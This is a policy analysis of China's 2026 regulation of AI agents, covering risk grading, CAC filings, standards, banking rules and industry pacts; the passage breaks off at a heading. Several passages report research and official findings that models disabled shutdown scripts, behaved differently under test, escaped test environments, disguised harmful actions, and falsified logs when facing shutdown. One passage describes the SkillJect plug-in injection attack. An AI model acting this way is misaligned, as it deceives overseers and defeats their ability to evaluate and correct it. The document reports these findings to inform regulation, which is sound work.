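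The draft keeps two of the three factors, scenario and intelligence, but replaces scale of use with the task. A triage agent would therefore get the same classification whether it was used in one clinic or 500 hospitals. Scale could still raise the grade in the second stage if assessors count everyone a fault might affect. A supplier to all 500 hospitals can make that count, but a single hospital can count only its own patients, so it may grade the agent lower.

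### What Framework 3.0 changed

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, two months after the draft standard. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, Xinhua's website, 2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the CAC's data and technology support centre helped draft it. Because the CAC would help decide which uses are open to agents under clause 11, the framework is a fair guide to how the CAC thinks about risk.

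TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still names scenario, intelligence and scale as the factors for grading. The largest change is the attention to agents, which now have their own category with four groups of risk. The triage agent could suffer from all of them:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals the agent's login to the booking system, or the hospital gives it access to records it doesn't need.
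- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands what the patient wants, or hidden instructions divert it to another goal.
- **Tools:** a compromised booking service returns false information, and the agent acts on it.
- **Memory:** details from an earlier patient distort the advice to the next one.

A new appendix on managing agent risks is about nine pages long in the Chinese text, while the appendix on grading principles is three. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, sees a structural shift in this. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen writes that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible real-world effects. Wen adds that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

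In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It acknowledges that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations. Under the draft standard, the grade depends on an estimate of probability, which for a new agent has to come largely from tests. If the model behaves better under test than in use, the grade will be too low, and the assessor will have no sign of it.

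The second passage is about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. TC260 warns that users can weaken or remove the models' safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. An agent built on such a model can have an accurate grade when it leaves its supplier and later become more dangerous on a customer's machine. The draft's reassessment duty would then fall on the operator, who may be a private user who doesn't know the standard exists.

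Chinese officials have suggested outside checks on companies that grade themselves. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators recheck a sample. A hospital that counted its missed heart attacks by consultation would then at least have to defend that choice to somebody else. Outside assessors also need good tests, and Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the same outlet that China still has to build up regular professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

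### A list of high-risk uses instead

Legislators could avoid much of this judgement by listing what counts as high-risk. Scholars at Nanjing University did this in a draft AI law of April 2026, an academic proposal without legal force. Their high-risk list names capabilities as well as sectors.

A list gives companies certainty, because they can look up a product and know whether stricter duties apply. They also can't avoid those duties by estimating a low probability of harm. If the list names capabilities, it covers powerful office agents that a list of sectors alone would miss. But a list treats everything on it alike, so a hospital's leaflet writer could face the same duties as its triage agent, and legislators would have to amend the list whenever agents gained a dangerous new ability. The TC260 draft can grade the leaflet writer and the triage agent differently, and it can cover new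 abilities under its intelligence heading. However, two honest assessors may reach different grades.

The two approaches could be combined. A law could list the sectors and capabilities that require a formal assessment, and the standard could determine how strict the resulting duties are. China Briefing expects a similar system, with heavier filing, assessment or licensing requirements for applications at the more serious levels.

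### Which gaps in clause 11 the standard would fill

The draft would give regulators a way to measure potential impact, which is the most important thing missing from clause 11. It would also help when an agent's scenario and potential impact suggest different risk levels. The agent that reorders printer paper for a hospital would probably be graded low-risk despite its sensitive setting, and the phone assistant that can empty a bank account would be graded higher than its everyday setting suggests. Agents that are neither sensitive nor trivial, such as one that advises farmers on pesticides, could be placed in one of three middle levels.

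But clause 11 has two tiers and the draft has five levels, and no official text connects them. Regulators might require filing from the third level upwards, in which case the triage agent would have to be filed even with the nurse's check. If they required it only from the fourth, the check would spare the hospital or its supplier the filing. A small difference in an estimate of human error could therefore decide whether the state examines the agent.

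The standard would only partly solve the problem of general-purpose agents. Because it grades applications, a hospital that uses an office agent for patient letters could grade that use separately from a law firm's use of the same agent. But the supplier, as a developer, would also have to grade the product, and would still have to choose between grading it for the riskiest customer and grading only the advertised uses.

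Even with a grading method, an authority would still have to decide which scenarios are open to agents, when testing must take place and who may order a recall. A high grade also does not mean that a product is faulty. The triage agent could be at the fourth level and work exactly as its supplier intended, while a first-level entertainment agent could have a defect that deletes its users' photographs. The draft's levels do not define a defect, so a regulator would need a separate definition to recall either agent.

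## Filing, testing and mandatory standards for high-risk uses

Clause 11 provides for filing and testing for agents in sensitive fields, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no national or local filing scheme specifically for agents. Suppliers have to use the procedures the CAC set up for algorithms and generative AI. These already cover many agents, but the tests focus much more on what a model writes than on what an agent may do. Banks and insurers have more detailed instructions in guiding opinions their regulator issued in June 2026.

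### Who has to file

The filing duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". In Chinese internet regulation, this roughly means that a service could shape what many people think or get them to act together, and regulators read the phrase broadly. A triage agent open to every patient would probably qualify. ZTE's warehouse scheduler would not, because only ZTE uses it and the generative AI measures exempt tools that an organisation does not offer to the public.

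There are two separate filings, and the older one is for algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) lists the five kinds that the 2022 rules cover: algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, search or filter, and schedule or make decisions. A provider whose algorithm meets the public-opinion test must file it and carry out a security assessment. Companies that supply the underlying technology for synthetic media must also file.

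The other filing is for generative AI services. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, call the combination "dual filing" and explain that a company has to file for different parts of its product separately. In a travel-booking agent, for example, the language model that interprets the request would need the generative AI filing, and the algorithms that search for and rank flights would need the algorithm filing.

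Many agents qualify for a lighter procedure because their makers use another company's model through a programming interface (API). If that model is already on file with the CAC, the agent's maker only has to register its application with the local cyberspace office.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Ranking, search, recommendation, scheduling and similar algorithms | The CAC |
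| Generative AI filing | A generative service that does not simply call a filed model | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC |
| Registration | An application that directly calls a filed model | The local cyberspace office |

Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi, two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, write in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that companies now add generative AI to customer service, marketing and training through APIs and agent tools, and often give too little thought to whether they may launch it straight away.

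Reed Smith notes that in practice only Chinese companies, or foreign companies with a presence in China, can apply. Yin and colleagues write that the CAC reviews products more cautiously if they depend on software or servers abroad, which often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require.

### From application to filing number

Under the 2022 rules, a provider must file an algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, so the rules allow filing after launch. The provider states its name, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment report. Once the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display.

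The generative AI filing is more demanding and in practice comes before launch. The applicant submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial office. Together, the two filings require a company to disclose the core of its system. Yin and colleagues list risk management, data protection, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, content moderation, and assessments of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity.

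The tests mainly cover the content a model produces. TC260 set them out in its Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services of February 2024, which it later turned into a recommended national standard. Under the 2024 text, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to inaccurate answers. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, which prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

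The whole filing process in Beijing took two months on average by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants to speed up the process. Companies elsewhere may wait longer, since Beijing handles the most filings of any city and has the most practice.

The latest official count is in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the CAC (国家网信办). By 31 October 2026, the CAC had recorded filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 applications or functions. The CAC added 133 of those filings in September and October, including three for services that run on the phone itself and one for a humanlike companion service. A live application must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so users can look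 up what it runs on.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Companies therefore completed 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. Registrations are growing faster, as one would expect if more companies are building on other companies' models, so a growing share of products goes through the lighter procedure.

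### What happens to unfiled services

The CAC can take an unfiled service offline. Yin and colleagues think this is most likely if the service has many users or produces illegal content. They cite the founder of the companion app Alien Chat, who is being criminally prosecuted over pornographic output rather than a missing filing.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the CAC acts against companies solely for failing to file. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Those products could have broken any of several rules, so the total is a poor measure of how often the CAC enforces the filing duty.

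Customers may enforce the filing requirement more reliably than inspectors do. The CAC's guidance, in CSET's translation, directs government offices to use only filed models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. Banks and insurers must check for a filing whenever they adopt an outside generative model. A supplier without a filing number therefore loses two of the largest groups of buyers in the upper tier, whether or not an inspector notices.

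### What changes when the filed product is an agent

A provider can describe a chatbot fairly well by its model and content filters. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and memory, any of which can change the day after filing.

In this example, the travel-booking agent's supplier completed every procedure in March. The changes below are hypothetical, and the last column is an inference from the rules for algorithms and generative AI, because regulators have not said how those rules apply to agents.

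| Part of the agent | Change after filing | Would the supplier have to update its filing or registration? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier switches to a newer model from another company | Very probably, because the displayed model name and number change |
| Instructions | "Find the cheapest flight" becomes "prefer partner airlines" | Perhaps, as a change to a ranking algorithm |
| Tools | A new plug-in lets the agent read its owner's email | Unclear |
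| Permissions | The agent may now pay up to 1,200 yuan without asking | Unclear, particularly if the owner changes the setting herself |
| Memory | The agent learns that its owner accepts almost any Friday flight | Very probably not, since every user's memory differs |

By July this agent could read private letters and spend money unasked, and still carry its March number.

The algorithm rules require a provider to report changes to the filed information within ten working days. But the notice for September and October records one changed filing, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. AI companies update their products far more often than that, so either most updates don't count as changes to the filing or companies don't report them. The recorded changes can be quite formal. In November, a filing was completed to extend Apple's AI service to tablets and laptops, according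 to a headline from the business news outlet 第一财经, which also published *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Plug-ins are the most worrying of the five, because they often come from strangers. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, describes a Chinese study called SkillJect. The researchers hid malicious code in helper scripts inside plug-ins for coding agents, and wrote innocent-looking instructions that led the agent to run it. The attack worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for simply inserting a malicious instruction. An authority that tested one of these agents without the plug-in would have learned very little about how the agent behaved with the plug-in.

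Filing again after every change would be impractical. If a supplier updates its agent every two weeks and a filing takes two months, the fourth update is out before officials finish reviewing the first. Regulators could instead have each supplier file limits on what its agent may do, such as which kinds of tools it can use and how much it can spend, and file again only to exceed them. This would work for changes to tools and permissions, but much less well for a new model, which can behave differently within the same limits.

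The MIIT uses another trigger in its notice of 6 November on devices with pre-installed agents. Makers must test that the agent and device work properly together before the device gets its network-access licence, and must assess the risk of fraud. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the device must stay consistent after licensing, and that the maker must report any "major change" to the ministry and have the device retested. Li's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) explains that agent developers must also check their agents against each device and operating system, and list the compatible models in the product's settings.

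This is the closest thing China has to official pre-market testing of agents themselves. It applies only to devices that need a network-access licence, so it doesn't cover an agent running in a hospital's data centre. Its reach also depends on which changes count as "major". A new processor clearly would, but a higher spending limit is a less clear case, even though it affects the owner's finances more.

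### Is there a filing scheme for agents?

On 9 November the CAC opened a single online system for filing new technologies, replacing its separate sites for algorithms and blockchain services. The announcement lists generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis (synthetic media), blockchain, and other new technologies and applications. The CAC could therefore add agents without building another system, but six months after the guidelines it had not listed them.

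Local governments seem to be concentrating on promoting agents. Beijing has promised only to explore a tiered system, and in July Wuhan consulted on measures to support agents and smart devices. Some city or province may be running a small pilot that has attracted no attention, but a supplier in December 2026 should still assume that it will file its agent as a generative AI service, as one or more algorithms, or as an application that calls someone else's model.

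### The registration platform and digital identity

The registration platforms that clause 4 proposes are more ambitious than filing, which gives the CAC information about a service. They would give agents digital identities, help agents find one another and, in the translation by Geopolitechs, hold information on each agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates. An airline's computer could use this kind of registry to check which agent is contacting it and who is responsible for that agent.

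Digital identity already exists in an early form. In July 2026 standards officials released GB/Z 185-2026, seven national documents on how agents connect. The "Z" marks them as guidance, which binds companies even less than a recommended standard. The documents cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of agents' abilities, discovery, collaboration and the use of tools. At the launch the organisers issued the first identity codes, more than 2,000, to agents in key industries, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

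The MIIT notice gives these codes more weight. Agents used on phones and similar devices should carry a unique code "with reference to" the same standards, so a licensing procedure now refers to a voluntary document.

A national registration platform with everything described in clause 4 does not appear to exist yet. According to Securities Times, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has opened an agent identity network to outside users. The academy is a state research institute that helped write the June guide for assistant agents. Its network could become part of the national platform or compete with it.

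An identity code does less than its nickname, an "ID card" for AI, suggests. If an agent sends a thousand fraudulent messages, the code can help investigators trace it to a developer. To find out why the agent sent them, investigators would need to know which model, tools and permissions it had at the time. The code helps with this only if somebody keeps an up-to-date record of those details linked to it.

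### Mandatory standards

The mandatory standards that clause 3 supports would have much more force than anything else in the guidelines, because the Standardization Law forbids companies to produce, sell, import or provide products or services that fail to meet them. The ban would apply whether an agent is a product or a service.

To create a mandatory standard, a ministry first proposes the project. For a hospital agent, that ministry would probably be the National Health Commission. The Standardization Administration, part of the market regulator SAMR, consults on the proposal and decides whether to approve it. The ministry then organises the drafting, publishes the draft for at least 60 days of comment, and has experts review it. Foreign governments may be able to comment through the World Trade Organization. Finally, the State Council or a body it authorises approves the standard, and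 companies usually get a transition period.

A standard can take effect about a year after consultation begins, as the one on labelling AI-generated content did. Officials published the draft in September 2024, issued the final text early in 2025 and brought it into force on 1 September 2025. Labelling is a fairly simple requirement, but a standard for triage agents would have to settle how many urgent cases an agent may miss, and doctors, hospitals and suppliers are likely to argue about that for longer.

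There appears to be no mandatory standard written for agents, either in force or in published draft, in healthcare, transport, media or public security. In media, the labelling standard applies to text, images and video that an agent generates, but not to its other actions. In healthcare, TC260's June draft guide is only guidance, but an agent that counts as a medical device would also have to meet the rules for those devices. The support in clause 3 does not seem to have led to anything specific to agents in transport or public security so far.

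### TC260's agent safety report

Any future standards will probably draw on a 90-page report on agent safety that TC260 published in spring 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety China, the report groups risks by four things an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and lists 11 threats with countermeasures for each. Most are practical problems that companies could face now, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to the next. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter interprets as a sign of some concern about losing control.

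TC260 proposes eight new standards and gives priority to six of them over the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework, which is also the most likely to appear soon, according to the newsletter. The priorities also include security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and security classification of agent applications. The July draft on grading AI applications partly covers classification. If TC260 keeps to its schedule, suppliers will have most of these standards by the spring of 2028. They will probably be recommended standards, like the grading draft.

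The testing standard may be the most useful of them, because question banks are a poor way to test an agent. Suppose an office agent answers "no" when asked "May I delete a client's files without asking?" It might still delete them when the disk is full and it has a backup to finish. A tester has to put the agent in that situation and observe what it does.

Chinese researchers are building such tests. A Fudan University team created AutoControl Arena, in which files, databases and tools run as real program code while a language model generates the dialogue. The code keeps the simulated world consistent, so a deleted file stays deleted, and the language model makes new scenarios easy to produce. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised harmful actions as legitimate work.

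Another group, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested ten leading models on tasks they could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they seemed likely to be shut down. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehavior, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how often it would happen in ordinary office work. But the results are a good reason to test agents under pressure before they get access to patients or money, and to check their logs against an independent record.

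### How it works in banking and insurance

On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guiding opinions, with 32 measures, on how banks and insurers should develop and use AI safely. The opinions cite the "AI+" policy and the new five-year plan as their basis, not the May guidelines, but they are a good indication of what the upper tier could look like in finance.

The opinions mention agents twice. Under Measure 5, institutions should explore building financial agents "prudently". Under Measure 25, they should protect agent systems against data leaks, polluted memory, misuse of tools, loss of control, and agents that exceed their identity or permissions. The opinions set out no separate procedure for agents, so the general duties apply.

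Suppose a regional bank wants to buy an agent that collects a small company's tax and sales records, estimates whether it can repay a loan, recommends an amount and drafts the contract. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

The bank first grades the application using the factors in Measure 15: how important the business is, how widely the bank will use the system, how much it affects customers, how far the bank depends on the model, and how complex the model is. The regulator sets no levels or thresholds, so two banks could grade the same agent differently.

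The grade hardly matters for this agent because measure 16 lists credit approval as high-risk. The list also includes moving funds, valuing assets, underwriting, paying insurance claims and managing risk, along with uses that directly concern customers' interests and affect whether a financial contract is concluded. In the English translation, most of these uses are high-risk whatever the technology. The Chinese sentence reads more naturally as covering only generative AI, so under that reading a bank's old statistical scoring model would not automatically count as high-risk.

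Before the agent goes live, the bank must check that the CAC has filed the model, if it comes from outside, and assess the model's performance, security and compliance. Institutions should develop test cases and measures for basic ability, usefulness in financial work, and reliability. They should also run stress tests and simulated attacks. The bank's risk management committee must then approve the agent, and the bank must report it to the regulator, as measure 29 requires for high-risk uses and for generative AI that serves the public.

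Once the agent is running, a person must review decisions that affect customers' rights or have substantial financial effects. The bank must keep the original data, the reasoning path and a record of any thresholds that triggered an action. If the bank cannot explain the agent's judgements well enough, the agent may only assist and a loan officer must make the final decision. This restriction will probably apply in most cases, because language models are hard to explain and their written reasoning does not always match how they reached an answer.

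Measure 17 requires the bank to define in advance when it will shut the agent down in an emergency and when it will retire the model. It might decide, for instance, to suspend the agent if loan officers overturn more than a tenth of its recommendations in a week. The bank also needs a backup system or a manual process to take over, which is expensive to maintain. If the agent handles 1,000 applications a day and the bank has kept only enough staff to handle 100, a five-day stoppage leaves 4,500 companies waiting, and managers will be reluctant to shut the agent down.

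The governing principle in finance is that whoever uses AI is responsible for it, so a bank is answerable for a loan agent even if a software company built it. Clause 11 leaves open who is responsible for general-purpose products. Measure 18 tells the bank to pass on some of the burden by contract. A large bank can insist on access to test results and advance notice of updates, but a small rural one will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

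The opinions also let each bank's committee approve its own scenarios for agents, whereas under clause 11 the CAC and the sector regulator decide which scenarios are open to them. The committee knows the bank's systems and customers, and the bank bears much of the loss if the agent lends badly. But the bank also saves on salaries if the agent goes live, and some of the harm falls on applicants whom the agent wrongly turns down. The regulator guards against lenient committees through inspections, and it promises strict penalties for violations. The opinions rank no higher than the guidelines, so any penalty would have to rest on banking or insurance law. Banks will probably comply anyway, because the same regulator supervises everything else they do.

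The 32 measures do not include recall. If the regional bank finds that its agent systematically underrates restaurants as borrowers, the bank can stop using the agent, have staff make the lending decisions and report the problem. The supplier may have sold the same agent to 40 other banks, but the opinions do not oblige it to warn them or repair their copies. The regulator could pass on a warning through the monitoring system it plans under measure 29, but each bank would then decide for itself whether to stop using the agent.

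## Self-regulation for low-risk uses

Unlike a bank with a loan agent, a company that sells an agent for planning holidays or drafting office email does not have to persuade a risk committee or notify a sector regulator. Apart from any filings with the CAC, it mostly has to regulate itself, alone or with others in the industry. The main industry pact so far is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which 20 organisations released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its signers promise to monitor their agents and cut off any that behave abnormally. The convention is voluntary, but privacy and consumer law bind a company whether or not it signs.

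### The Wuzhen convention

The convention implements the industry self-regulation part of the guidelines, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) led the founding group. The other founders include the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu and Douyin, the phone makers Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, and the security firms Sangfor, QiAnXin and 360.

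National Business Daily's website (每经网) quoted four of the eight commitments in two bulletins, *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026) and *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026). Science and Technology Daily reported the wording on security and interoperability. The entries below on trust and user rights follow the brief summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact to Govern* (2026).

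| Commitment | What the signers undertake to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Trust | Set up ways to verify agents |
| 2. Interconnection | Build shared systems for registering agents, finding them and routing their messages |
| 3. Interoperability | Open up interfaces and let agents delegate tasks to one another, while respecting each party's rights |
| 4. Security | Assess risks, monitor running agents, cut off abnormal ones, and share and handle risks jointly |
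| 5. Governance | Build rules into agents, test compliance, and resist exploitative algorithms and black-market uses |
| 6. User rights | Protect users' privacy and consumer rights |
| 7. Use in industry | Develop cheap tools and agents for real work |
| 8. Shared access | Support open source, international standards and local deployment |

About half of this is industrial policy. The third commitment also covers a commercial dispute among the signers. A phone maker wants its assistant to order dinner through any app, while the app's owner may want customers to see its screens and advertisements. The signers promise to lower such barriers in an "orderly" way, through equal consultation, so an app owner can keep refusing without clearly violating the commitment.

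The fourth commitment matters most for faulty agents. Suppose an office agent starts deleting hundreds of emails a minute. An automatic cut-off would stop it, but it would not restore the emails or fix the fault in other customers' copies. Joint handling could help those customers. If Xiaomi found that a popular plug-in was stealing passwords, it could warn Huawei and OPPO before their users installed it.

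The founders say they will lead in keeping the commitments and accept oversight by industry bodies and the public. None of the reports above mentions a complaints procedure, a penalty for breaking the convention or a duty to remove a faulty product. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), a commentary reposted from the company-data firm Tianyancha, says the convention is not binding. It proposes judging the results by whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep key records when agents work together, and whether someone can locate and stop an abnormal operation. An outsider could check the first by using the product, but checking the other two requires access to the company's logs, which the public does not have.

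### Stricter pacts for payments and personal data

An industry pact can be much more specific. On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China, guided by the central bank, published one for agents that make payments. Xinhua reported that members must agree the limits of an agent's authority with the user, cap transactions, handle complaints, and give users an easy way to switch agent payments off. They must also explore "know your agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers.

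Before a member lets agents start payments by themselves, it should report the plan to the association and evaluate the plan's effectiveness, security and ethics. It should also have human support, emergency procedures and a way to fall back to an earlier arrangement. This would give a travel-booking agent in the lower tier a kind of pre-launch check through the company that processes its payments. However, the association is an industry body, and its account does not describe a power to refuse a plan.

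A third pact, released at a forum in Beijing on 13 July, covers personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names the China Internet Association as the pact's publisher and Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba among the first 31 signers. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said the pact requires companies to control risks at each stage from collecting data to storing and processing it, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026).

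### Who acts, and what happens on failure

The guidelines include conventions among several methods for low-risk agents. Clause 11 names four methods, and clauses 12 to 14 add detail on testing, industry rules and credit. The last column of the table below is partly inference, because the guidelines set no penalties of their own.

| Method | Who acts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | It is expected to fix the problem, but nobody need find out |
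| Information reporting | Not specified | Not specified |
| Platform management | App stores, agent stores and development platforms | The platform can refuse or remove the agent under its own terms |
| Third-party testing (clause 12) | Testing and certification bodies | The agent gets no certificate, but the company can still sell it |
| Industry rules (clause 13) | Associations and large companies | Criticism, or whatever sanction the members have agreed |
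| Credit evaluation (clause 14) | Industry organisations | A worse rating, and "lawful" discipline |

The guidelines contain no checklist for self-assessment. A Siemens vice president for cybersecurity, quoted by Science and Technology Daily, suggested questions that would make a reasonable start. They ask whether someone has verified the agent's identity, whether the task's purpose and the agent's permissions are clear, and who is responsible, who supervises, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The maker of an office agent could answer all of these in a few pages, though the answers would be much more useful if it had to show them to someone.

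Clause 12, as translated by Geopolitechs, provides for outside testers who would examine an agent's functions, performance, quality and compliance, and help users choose between products. The testers would also recognise one another's results, so a small developer would not have to pay for the same test in several cities.

How much a certificate is worth depends on the test. Under the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's draft, an agent's score is

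T = (points earned ÷ maximum points) × 100

and it must score above a threshold of at least 80. Testers should use at least ten items for each required ability. Suppose a test has 200 items worth five points each, and ten of them check whether the agent asks before deleting files. An agent that fails all ten loses 50 of 1,000 points. If it also loses 50 points elsewhere, it still scores 90.

The draft partly remedies this by saying that testers should deduct further points for harmful acts, such as malicious deletion or leaking private data, and may fail an agent outright for illegal ones. But it doesn't set the size of the deductions. It also lets the organisers adjust the threshold and the weights to suit the business, and lets a company run the test alone, with others or through a third party. Two certificates at the same level could therefore represent quite different tests, which would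 make mutual recognition risky.

Under clause 13, associations and large companies are to write rules on compliant functions, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. Platforms are to adopt fair terms that set out the rights and duties of suppliers and users. The platforms' terms may have more practical effect than these industry rules, because a platform can enforce its terms by removing a product, as plug-in directories already do. The terms are also contracts, so a user or developer may be able to sue over them.

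The credit ratings in clause 14 would count concealed defects against a company. This matters for any future recall, which cannot begin until somebody knows about the fault. If a supplier learned that its agent sometimes deleted photographs and didn't disclose it, an industry body could lower its rating, and customers who check ratings might choose another supplier. Clause 14 sensibly penalizes companies for hiding defects rather than for having them, since companies would disclose fewer faults if every disclosure lowered their rating. But participation is voluntary, so the companies most likely to hide defects have the least reason to join.

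### What the law still requires

The Personal Information Protection Law applies in both tiers. It classes financial accounts and a person's movements as sensitive information, which the travel-booking agent would expose if a fault showed some users other people's itineraries and bank account numbers. The company must have a specific and necessary purpose for handling this information and, where it relies on consent, must get separate consent for it. It must also assess the impact on users before handling the information and keep the assessment for at least three years.

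Once it discovers the leak, the company must take remedial measures immediately and notify the authorities. It must also tell affected users, unless its measures effectively prevent harm. For serious violations of the law, the authorities can fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and can suspend the business. A user who suffers a loss can claim damages, and the company is liable unless it proves it was not at fault.

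These duties come fairly close to a recall, because the company has to act on a fault in a product already in use. But they cover only personal data, so if the same agent booked the wrong flight without exposing anyone's information, the user would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### The case for self-regulation

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. A technology alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun district issued its *Technical requirements for construction of agents* (2026) on 12 June, and it took effect the next day. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect the day it was published, seven months before the three bodies issued the guidelines. For a mandatory standard, public comment alone takes at least 60 days. Agents can change substantially in that time, so an early rule that companies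 can easily revise may be more useful than a late one with legal force.

There are also too many low-risk agents for officials to examine each one. The CAC and local offices complete only about 100 generative AI filings and registrations a month, while development platforms let people with little technical skill build an agent in an afternoon. Testing every recipe helper would leave officials less time to test hospital agents.

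A free self-assessment spares small developers the expense of a commissioned test, and the Wuzhen signers have also promised cheap tools. The risk for small developers is that their largest competitors write the rules. The Wuzhen founders have invited others to take part, and the payments pact forbids members from restricting users' choice through exclusive deals, forced bundling or subsidised prices.

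### Objections and replies

A company that assesses its own agent gains from a favourable result, so it may test the agent on easy tasks or stop looking once it finds nothing wrong. Defenders of self-regulation point to technical controls that leave evidence. Tencent vice president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that the company's approach is to log data access and tool use throughout, block high-risk operations automatically and keep backups against accidental loss. Such logs would make a dishonest assessment easier to expose if someone outside the company can inspect them.

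Earlier pledges included some outside checking. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which call for rigorous model testing and more transparency. When CAICT and others released an expanded version in July 2025, CAICT promised to follow up through disclosure and testing, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). If CAICT did the same for the Wuzhen convention and published each company's results, including the bad ones, that would largely answer the objection.

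Another objection is that the convention is not voluntary in practice. CAICT is a research institute under the MIIT, and the CAC supervises the federation that organised the drafting. On 17 July the CAC had proposed an international initiative on "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability" of agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. The convention's first three commitments cover the same subjects in the same order. A company that needs the CAC's filings and the MIIT's device licences would hesitate to decline to sign.

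CAICT's vice president Ao Li defends a central role for a body with public credibility. Ao says that connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials, and that someone has to provide shared services such as identity management. Rival companies would probably struggle to agree on which of them should do it. State backing may also make signers take their promises more seriously. The drawback is that officials can press companies to comply without issuing a formal decision, which leaves a company with nothing to challenge in court.

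Scale is the hardest problem for the lower tier. If a shopping agent had 50 million users who each placed one order a week, and it duplicated one order in 10,000, it would make 5,000 mistakes a week. At an average of 40 yuan each, these would cost users more than 10 million yuan a year. Few people would go to court over 40 yuan, and an assessor who looked at one user at a time would call the agent low-risk.

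Defenders of the lighter approach would look for such patterns after launch. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposes verifying agents beforehand, auditing their behaviour while they run and tracing the cause of problems afterwards, with a shared platform to monitor security across agents. Under consumer law, consumer associations at provincial level and above can also sue on behalf of large numbers of people, but an association would first have to notice the pattern. It might receive a few dozen complaints about duplicate orders, while the company's own records would show all 5,000 a week.

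## Whether Chinese recall law covers software agents

A company that finds duplicate orders in its records could repair its shopping agent the same day, but general law determines whether it has to. General law also governs recalls in the upper tier, because clause 11 creates no recall power and relies on existing laws and rules. Those rules clearly cover an agent built into a device. They might cover a program that users install, though recent guidance from the Supreme People's Court makes this less likely. They probably don't cover an agent that runs on its provider's servers, but the authorities can order the provider to stop a dangerous consumer service.

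### The duty to act on a defect

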